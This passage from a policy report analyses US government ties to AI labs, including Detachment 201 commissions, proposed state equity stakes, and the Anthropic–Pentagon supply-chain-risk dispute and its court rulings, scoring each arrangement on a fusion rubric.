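Detachment 201 is an Army Reserve unit for senior people from technology companies. The executives in it clearly take military orders, though only for a small part of the year, whereas it is not public who gives orders to OpenAI's engineers at military commands. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced the unit on 13 June 2025 as an initiative to "fuse cutting-edge tech expertise with military innovation". But members keep their company jobs, and the Army has no known authority over what they do there.

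The first four members were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier led research at OpenAI. The idea came at least partly from industry. Sankar said he had first offered to join about a year and a half earlier and had recruited the other three, according to the USA Today article *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* (Mayes-Osterman, 2025).

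### Rank, hours and legal status

All four became lieutenant colonels, a rank that normally takes about 17 years to reach. Lieutenant colonels are senior in an ordinary unit, but at the Pentagon theirs is often the lowest rank that gets an officer into meetings, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article. The Army could legally have made them colonels, but that would have required Senate confirmation. The part-time pay is roughly $10,000 a year, and Sankar promised to donate his to a soldiers' charity.

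The Army calls the members "senior advisors" who work on particular projects. Early reports put the commitment at about 120 hours a year. The Army stated a minimum of 112 hours, or fourteen eight-hour days, for the three executives who joined in June 2026. Members can do some of the work remotely. These three executives signed eight-year contracts as Individual Mobilization Augmentees, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). Augmentees are reservists whom the military assigns individually to its regular organizations instead of to a reserve unit that trains together.

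Reservists are subject to military law while on duty, so an executive commissioned as a lieutenant colonel can face a court-martial for refusing a lawful order. For the rest of the year, the executive answers to the company.

### What joint command would require

*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes command and control as a commander's authority and direction over assigned forces to complete a mission. Joint command of a lab would extend that authority to company staff. They could then receive binding orders about the company's own work from a single chain of authority, much as staff at wartime Los Alamos could from General Groves.

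More recently, General Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command at the same time, so the staff of both answered to him. The equivalent for a lab would be a general who directed both a military cyber unit and the lab's security researchers, and could move people or computing power between them.

A commission in Detachment 201 almost certainly doesn't give the Army control over an executive's company. If a general told a member who worked at OpenAI to finish a study of drone defenses by Friday, the member would have to obey while on duty. An order to delay the next version of ChatGPT would almost certainly have no legal force, because military orders must relate to military duty and the member's power over ChatGPT comes from OpenAI. The member might agree to the delay as a favor, but OpenAI's chief executive could reverse it.

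The Army's ethics rules make joint command even less likely. Members may not work in uniform on anything that affects their own financial interests, and the release date of a company's main product plainly could affect them. The rule is meant to stop executives from using their Army positions to help their companies, but it also prevents the Army from running those companies through them.

How membership works is further evidence. By June 2026 the Army was describing Weil as OpenAI's former chief product officer, and nobody from OpenAI was in the second group, so whoever took over his job evidently did not inherit a place in the unit. In a real command structure, authority goes with the post, so when a commander of the 4th Infantry Division leaves, the division's soldiers have to obey the next one.

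The Army's strongest power over the members is mobilization. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, called them "deployable assets", and in a national emergency the president can call up reservists for as long as two years. A call-up would take an executive away from a lab but wouldn't give the government control over the lab's work. Losing one executive would be an inconvenience, but if dozens of a lab's key researchers held commissions, officials could disrupt the lab by calling them up. The services are recruiting more widely, and the Army also offers commissions to engineers with three to five years' experience. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Navy plans to bring technology experts into its Reserve through the unit. But people choose to join these programs, and a lab worried about call-ups could consider who had joined when it assigned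 work.

### The dispute over recusal

The main criticism is that the executives have a financial interest in what the Army buys. OpenAI won its $200 million Pentagon agreement within days of the swearing-in, and Meta had just announced a plan with Anduril to pursue military contracts. Dru Brenner-Beck, a former Army lawyer, told USA Today that the four had "blatant conflicts of interest". The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on 1 July 2025 to investigate. According to MeriTalk, the group warned that the executives might use nonpublic government information to benefit their employers.

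The Army at first offered only limited assurances about conflicts of interest. Steve Warren, an Army spokesman, said the executives would not make purchasing decisions. Military.com reported that they would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, and that there was almost no systematic oversight of the potential conflicts.

A year later, another Army spokesman, Orlandon Howard, gave a fuller answer in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. The law also bars them from choosing vendors.

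These accounts may both be accurate, because the Army's rule covers what Bosworth does as an officer and doesn't necessarily stop him from working on a headset for soldiers at Meta. Members are also barred from sharing information with their civilian employers, according to The Blaze, but that is hard to enforce. An executive who has spent a week with soldiers whose drones keep losing their signal will remember it when planning next year's products.

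The rules seem to have limited some assignments. Sankar said in July 2025 that he would work on recruitment because lawyers had to clear his topics, and Miller later said that Sankar could not work on any AI program as a reservist. Yet Howard told Baker for *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026) that the unit focuses on technologies including cyber and AI. Miller's and Howard's statements can both be true if the lawyers treat each member differently. A strict reading of the recusal rule would probably keep many members away from the subjects they know best.

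General advice is harder to police than contracts. An officer who persuades generals that every brigade needs AI agents helps create a market for several suppliers without choosing one. Toh and Ayoub similarly note that the members' input could lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. This is a good reason to worry about the Army's judgment, but it is not evidence that the state controls the companies, since the companies would be influencing the state.

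Critics also asked why the advisers needed uniforms, since the Pentagon already hires outside specialists as "highly qualified experts". Warren told USA Today that part of the purpose was "getting them on the inside" and making them feel invested. Miller said that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. Both reasons suggest that commissions would increase trust and access, which advisers need, rather than authority over a company.

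The military routinely gives direct commissions to doctors and chaplains, and in 1942 the Army made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general. Knudsen had left the company in 1940 to run war production for the government, so his case is a poor precedent for executives who keep their jobs. Military.com's nearly two dozen sources, who included officials and congressional aides, strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but almost all of them criticized how the Army had introduced the unit.

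### What the unit has done

The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investments in the Army's own factories, and early strategies for autonomous systems and drone defenses. Miller added that members had helped plan how to place software developers in operational units and had helped adapt ideas from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

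Almost all of this evidence comes from the Army, which has a reason to present the experiment as a success, and the descriptions are too vague to show how much difference the advice made. They are still useful for judging fusion, because every item on the list concerns the Army's own work and none involves the Army telling Meta or OpenAI what to build. The item on drone defenses is the most sensitive, because OpenAI had agreed in December 2024 to work on such systems with Anduril. The Army has not said which member advised on them.

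The second group consists of Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. None of the jobs the Army listed for them was at a frontier lab. The Army has cut the time it takes to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six months.

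### Former officials at the labs

Officials also move from government to AI labs. In June 2024, Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a few months after leaving the NSA and Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) said he would help protect its models and its customers' data, and would sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee makes recommendations to the full board on safety and security decisions for all of the company's projects.

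Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded with "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). A company that expects Chinese hackers to try to steal its weights has an obvious use for someone who spent years working against them, so Snowden was wrong to assume that there could be only one reason to appoint a former NSA director. The appointment also gave OpenAI someone who knew its future customers. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to deal with any conflict of interest before it won a $3.5 million contract from Nakasone's old command, and got no reply. There is no public evidence that Nakasone was involved in that contract.

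A board seat carries more power over a company than a reserve commission does, but Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board does not give that power to the government. The board chose him, and as a director he owes his loyalty to OpenAI. In the Amtrak case, by contrast, the government had the right to appoint most of the directors. Nakasone may well see problems the way the NSA does, and other directors may defer to him on security, but they can also outvote him.

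Military law could make this tie look stronger than it is, because whether officials can give a person orders matters much less than whether those orders can cover the company's decisions. Retired career officers who draw a pension remain subject to military law, and the Army can recall them to duty. Formally, the Army therefore has authority over Nakasone all year, but over Bosworth for only a few weeks. That year-round authority does not mean the Army runs OpenAI's board.

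OpenAI has continued to hire people with government experience. In June 2026 it recruited Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). On 2 November it announced that Dan Driscoll would become a senior counselor. As secretary of the Army, Driscoll had sworn in the second Detachment 201 group less than five months earlier. His job at OpenAI includes helping its teams understand what national security institutions need.

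Driscoll could therefore influence what OpenAI builds, perhaps more than any member of Detachment 201 has, but only as long as the company finds his advice useful. If OpenAI ignores him, it has only wasted his salary, whereas officials could replace or punish the managers of a lab under joint command that ignored an order. The two arrangements can look the same from outside while everyone agrees, so the best evidence would come from a disagreement. No such disagreement involving Detachment 201 or these former officials is public.

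### Detachment 201's scores

The scores below are for OpenAI in June 2025 and cover only Weil's membership of the unit. Meta's scores would be the same because Bosworth was also a member.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | Weil's role was to advise the Army, and it gave officers no say over OpenAI's plans |
| Custody of model weights | 0 | A commission gives the Army no access to a lab's models |
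| Exclusivity | 0 | Members come from several companies, which all sell to other customers |
| Security clearances | 0 | The Army picks its officers, and OpenAI picks its own staff and leaders |
| State equity | 0 | A commission gives the state no shares |
| Joint command | 1 | Weil held posts on both sides, but Army orders did not cover his work at OpenAI |

This arrangement scores 1 on joint command because the scale gives that score when people hold posts on both sides. The score is generous, since Lockheed Martin surely employs reservists too and scored 0. The difference is that the Army recruited Weil and Bosworth because of their senior company jobs and encouraged them to stay in those jobs. A 1 would normally suggest partial fusion, but here the Army and the companies shared advice and not decisions.

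The score would rise to 2 if an officer could use a member's commission to direct the company's staff or products. OpenAI's score would fall to 0 once nobody at the lab held a commission in the unit.

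## Government shareholdings and the proposals for AI labs

A government that owned enough shares in a lab could choose directors itself, whereas Paul Nakasone was made a director of OpenAI by the company's board. In June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for public stakes in the leading labs, and by July OpenAI was reportedly discussing a public stake in the company. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any lab issuing shares to the US government.

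Shares come with several rights, which a company can separate. Dividends provide income but no control over the company. Shareholders with voting rights elect directors and approve large steps such as mergers, but don't normally vote on what the company researches or when it releases a product. A board seat gives its holder inside information and one vote among several. A veto lets its holder block certain decisions but not initiate any. At an AI lab, the right to appoint a majority of the directors would matter most, because the board can replace the chief executive, who decides what to train.

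### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company. It paid about $8.9 billion, most of it in grants already awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the stock market regulator, sets out the voting terms. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote as it chooses on any proposal that would break the agreement, make the agreement harder for Intel to keep, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government.

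The last of those exceptions matters for an AI lab because it would let the government vote as it liked on a shareholder proposal to stop working for the military, although a 9.9% stake would rarely decide the result. On most other questions, the stake strengthens Intel's management against its other shareholders. If all shareholders vote, opponents of the board now need about 55% of the votes that the government doesn't hold.

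The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's holding in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. At a share price of $100, the government would pay about $19 billion less than the shares were worth, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's managers can still sell the factories, but doing so has become very expensive. A shareholder without a board seat can therefore still put pressure on a major decision.

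U.S. Steel is the opposite case, because the state has vetoes but almost no ownership. Japan's Nippon Steel bought all of the company's common stock in June 2025 for about $14.2 billion, and U.S. Steel issued a "golden share" to the US government as part of a national security agreement. Nippon Steel's *Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) lists the decisions that need consent from the president or a presidential designee, including moving the headquarters, production or jobs abroad, cutting a promised $11 billion investment, buying competitors in the United States, and closing certain plants. The company's charter voids any act taken without a required consent, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*.

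Trump holds these powers personally while he is president, and federal agencies take them over afterwards (Associated Press, *Trump gets 'golden share' power in U.S. Steel buyout*, 2025). The share also carries the right to appoint one "independent" director. Trump gave the seat to a Commerce Department lawyer for as long as the lawyer works for the government (Trump, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025), so the director is not independent of the state, though possibly independent of Nippon Steel.

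| Right | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | The same as other common shareholders | None |
| Votes | With the board, apart from the exceptions | None, except to choose one director |
| Board seats | None | One of up to nine |
| Vetoes | None | On the listed decisions |
| Equity score | 1 | 2 |

U.S. Steel scores higher than Intel because the state's special share in U.S. Steel gives it a say over major decisions, while its 9.9% stake in Intel does not let it decide anything. But at U.S. Steel the state can only block decisions, and only those on a set list. Nippon Steel appoints the other eight directors, who can still decide what kinds of steel to develop. A golden share in a lab would also have to be judged by which decisions it covers. A veto over moving the headquarters would not affect research, but a veto over large training runs would score a 2 on research as well as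 on equity.

### Three proposals for the labs

Trump's proposal is the vaguest. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters aboard Air Force One that the public could become "a partner with the companies", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. He gave no percentage and did not mention voting rights. Axios's *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* described the stakes under discussion as voluntary.

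Trump's advisers disagreed about who should get the shares. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The choice matters a good deal for fusion because a fund would make the government a shareholder, with whatever votes came with the shares. Shares in children's accounts would belong to families, and the state might have no stake at all.

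OpenAI's idea dates back to early 2025, when Sam Altman suggested government stakes to the administration. The company publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026, and in early July the Financial Times reported that it had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the value of that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The talks were at an early stage, and it is unclear from the reports whether the shares would carry votes.

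None of the other developers had shown signs of joining. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* noted that Anthropic would not add to an unnamed source's account, so the denial is weaker than the headline suggests.

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is much more detailed. It would impose a tax, payable in new shares, that leaves a public fund with 50% of each company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the fund. The company would also owe matching shares whenever it issued stock later, so the fund's half would not shrink.

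The fund would receive half of every class of stock, including any class that gives founders extra votes. Founders who held 60% of the votes would keep 30%, and the fund would hold 50%. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the fund's shares and fill as many board seats as the votes allowed, which could be nearly all of them. In many companies the candidate with the most votes wins each seat, so the other shareholders could tie with the fund only if they all backed the same rivals.

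The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders presented the votes as a form of public control over AI companies. The bill therefore aims at control as well as money, unlike OpenAI's idea as described so far.

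The bill has some protections against presidential control. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for serious failings. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use them to coordinate competitors. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that last rule when the fund's directors at every lab had the same goals. The doubt is reasonable, because if directors at four labs each concluded that public safety required a six-month delay, the labs would slow down together without any commissioner arranging it. People who worry about a race between labs might welcome that, but it would give one public body great influence over the whole field.

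The plan covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics, and would force them to separate AI from their other business within 90 days. Google would have to split up, and xAI could not stay inside SpaceX.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) announces a bill that would allow the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year. At the expected size of $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. But the bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends, and some labs have no profits to distribute. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) cites a projection in internal OpenAI documents of a $14 billion loss for 2026.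 A commission that had promised voters $1,000 each might press the labs to earn more, which would be hard to reconcile with its safety goals.

### Legal obstacles and what has happened since

The Intel deal is a poor legal model for the labs. The government could exchange CHIPS Act grants for Intel shares because Congress had already provided the money, but no similar fund exists for AI developers. Stan (2026) concluded in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump's plan had no legal mechanism. According to Axios, a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress, even if they gave the shares willingly. Paying the proceeds to citizens would need one in any case, because federal spending requires an appropriation.

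Sanders's bill would be such an act, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that a "tax" of half a company is a seizure of property for which the Constitution requires compensation. In the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend said that a tax paid in stock would not give the government a controlling stake. That may be true of the version two law professors had proposed, but it's hard to believe of a 50% tax that comes with votes and board seats.

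The government could still buy shares, as it did at Intel, if a lab needed money badly enough. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute count showing that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, so it has no objection in principle. But the government has less to offer the strongest labs. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it listed on the stock market, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). That is more than ten times what the government put into Intel. A lab that could no longer attract investors would be in a much weaker position.

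The closest thing to a transfer so far is a personal gift. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders would make a large donation to Trump Accounts, but he did not name the founder or the amount. Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the gift would come in the following weeks. Even if the founder donated Anthropic stock, the company would not have issued any shares to the government.

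### Would a passive stake make the state a softer regulator?

Some critics worry more about how a stake would affect the government than how it would affect the lab. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters that a government with shares would care less about protecting the public interest and more about "ensuring that its investment pays off". On this view, a 5% holding gives officials a reason to approve a risky model, even though it gives them no say over research.

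The money alone would give the government only a weak reason to avoid delaying a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which the federal government spends in five or six hours. The government already gains from the labs' success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%.

Politics is a better reason to worry. A share price is public and easy to boast about, and Trump said about the Intel deal that he "should be a stockbroker." If millions of children's accounts held AI shares, a safety order that lowered prices would upset their parents. A stake in a single lab would also tempt officials to favor it over its competitors. Altman's plan for equal stakes would remove most of that temptation, but officials would still have a reason to protect the established labs from newcomers.

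So Chilson's worry is plausible, though nobody can test it on a lab until the government owns part of one. The best evidence would be officials treating two similar models differently when the state held shares in only one of the labs that made them. Even then, more lenient regulation would be evidence of a conflict of interest rather than fusion, because the state would be making fewer of the lab's decisions.

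The objection is also right that a passive stake gives no say over research. But the government hardly needs shares for that kind of influence. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request only days before the 5% talks became public. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor. Altman had the idea more than a year before the delay, so the delay can't have prompted it. Still, a gift to an official who can hold up the giver's main product is not entirely voluntary, and it is worth watching whether labs that give nothing wait longer for approval.

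The government may not remain a passive shareholder in Intel. The company warned its shareholders that the Commerce Department can change its agreement with Intel, without Intel's consent, to comply with future federal laws. A later Congress could therefore give the government a more active role as a shareholder.

### Scores for the labs and the proposals

The scores below are for December 2026 and count only the powers that come with shares. Each proposal is scored as if the government had adopted it.

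| Arrangement | State equity | Government say over research | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI today | 0 | 0 | There is no known US government stake |
| Trump's "partnership" | Unknown | Unknown | Trump gave no percentage or voting terms, and the shares might go to families |
| 5% from each major lab | 1 | 0 | A state fund would have too few votes to settle anything |
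| Sanders's 50% | 2 | At least 1 | The fund would hold half the votes and could probably fill most board seats |

The 5% plan's equity score would fall to 0 if the shares went straight into private accounts, and rise to 2 if they came with a veto like the one the government holds at U.S. Steel. The labs today and the 5% plan both score 0 on the other four criteria, because small shareholders have no control over a company's models, customers or staff.

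Sanders's plan is harder to score on those four. Custody and joint command would probably stay at 0, since directors act through the board and don't give staff operational orders. But a board controlled by the fund could choose the chief executive and refuse to release a model. If commissioners told their directors how to vote, clearances, exclusivity and research would all score 2. The lab would then be more like Amtrak, where the government appoints most of the directors, than like Intel.

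## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract term that Anthropic refused to accept. The dispute is the best available test of whether a lab that became a military supplier in 2024 or 2025 could refuse a request and leave. Anthropic sued and kept most of its business, but the government did much more than stop buying from it.

### What each side wanted

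The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for AI tools. In fall 2025, officials told Anthropic that it could put Claude there only if it dropped all its restrictions and allowed "all lawful uses" by the Pentagon and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while both bans applied.

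Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for them. Amodei said he based this judgment on his knowledge of how the models fail, and was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law was outdated. Congress wrote the existing rules before AI could search through records on millions of people, so a use could be legal and still do what those rules were meant to prevent. For example, an analyst who may lawfully buy phone location records could have a model turn them into a record of the daily movements of everyone in a city.

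The Pentagon replied that elected officials, not a company, should decide what the military may do within the law. It also objected on practical grounds. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, describes the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses. An officer tracking phones near a foreign embassy might not know whether the contract counts that as mass surveillance of Americans, and might have no time to find out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic could have offered exceptions by phone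 as a concession in negotiations, even if troops in combat would have no time to call.

The Pentagon grew more suspicious of Anthropic after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that such questions raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to that use.

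Anthropic was in a better position than the Pentagon to judge Claude's reliability. Its surveillance argument is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for a company to set the limit for the whole military. Still, neither side had to persuade the other. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and if officials had accepted, Anthropic would simply have lost a customer.

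### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

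It was never clear what such an order would have required. If it had covered only the existing Claude models, it would have changed little besides the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used its classified copies or switch them off. Anthropic could also have argued that the two bans were part of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer must normally meet even under a priority order. An order to train a new model that refused less would have gone much further, because officials would have been directing a training run, which scores a 2 on research.

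Hegseth did not carry out this threat. Judge Lin later found it inconsistent with the designation, because invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A supplier can be both, and an untrustworthy one is most dangerous when the military can't do without it. But an official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software.

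### The orders of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

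A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Several agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed Claude from a site where agencies get AI tools, and the Treasury soon stopped using Claude. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that had built a classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders.

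The written justification came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. One partner, which had paid it millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in force, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue for 2026.

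### Two designations under two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 9 March the company therefore sued in two courts, which eventually reached opposite results.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review it |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
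| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to two of three judges |
| Result | Judge Lin blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August | The court left the designation in force in April and upheld it on 25 September |

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on commerce and the designation under the 2010 law. CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* that she delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal, and that she left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. The broadest measures were therefore in force for about five weeks.

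The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the military gets AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

#### Judge Lin's reasons

In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling the company a security risk, and Hegseth raised the possibility only after the quarrel became public. In his announcement he attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the company had become more of a risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

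Judge Lin also held that the 2010 law did not apply. Congress wrote it to deal with hidden sabotage, such as malicious code in a component, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It also changed its explanation. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of tampered future versions.

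The Pentagon had broken its own procedures too. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and it never explained why milder steps would not work. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, assessed it himself. The government's lawyers also conceded that nobody had legal authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

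Anthropic did not win on every point. Judge Lin rejected its claim that the president had clearly exceeded his powers in ordering agencies to stop using Claude. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

#### Why one designation still stands

Two weeks after that ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. In remarks reported by Vincent, he correctly noted that the Pentagon had designated the company under two laws and that the D.C. Circuit had not blocked the designation it was reviewing. He expected a decision in the next month or two and thought the D.C. court was more oriented toward national security. The court ruled for the Pentagon 15 days later.

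Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, said the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. The majority thought this was enough for officials to find a risk that the company might deny them some uses of the product, even if its intentions were noble. They thought the lack of advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later sent objections and Hegseth rejected them. They had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

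Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the 2018 law covers only deliberate deception, because it mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions. She thought Congress did not mean it to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. Her reading seems better than the majority's, because every AI company shapes its models through training, and so the majority's reading could cover almost any lab that limits military use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

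The majority's worry about opaque models is harder to answer. At a July hearing, government lawyers told Judge Lin that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). But the same is true of the OpenAI and Google models that the Pentagon was installing at the time.

#### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed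 rulings that favored the executive branch, though three is a small number and such rehearings are rare.

In the San Francisco case, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal the August ruling, but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

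### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

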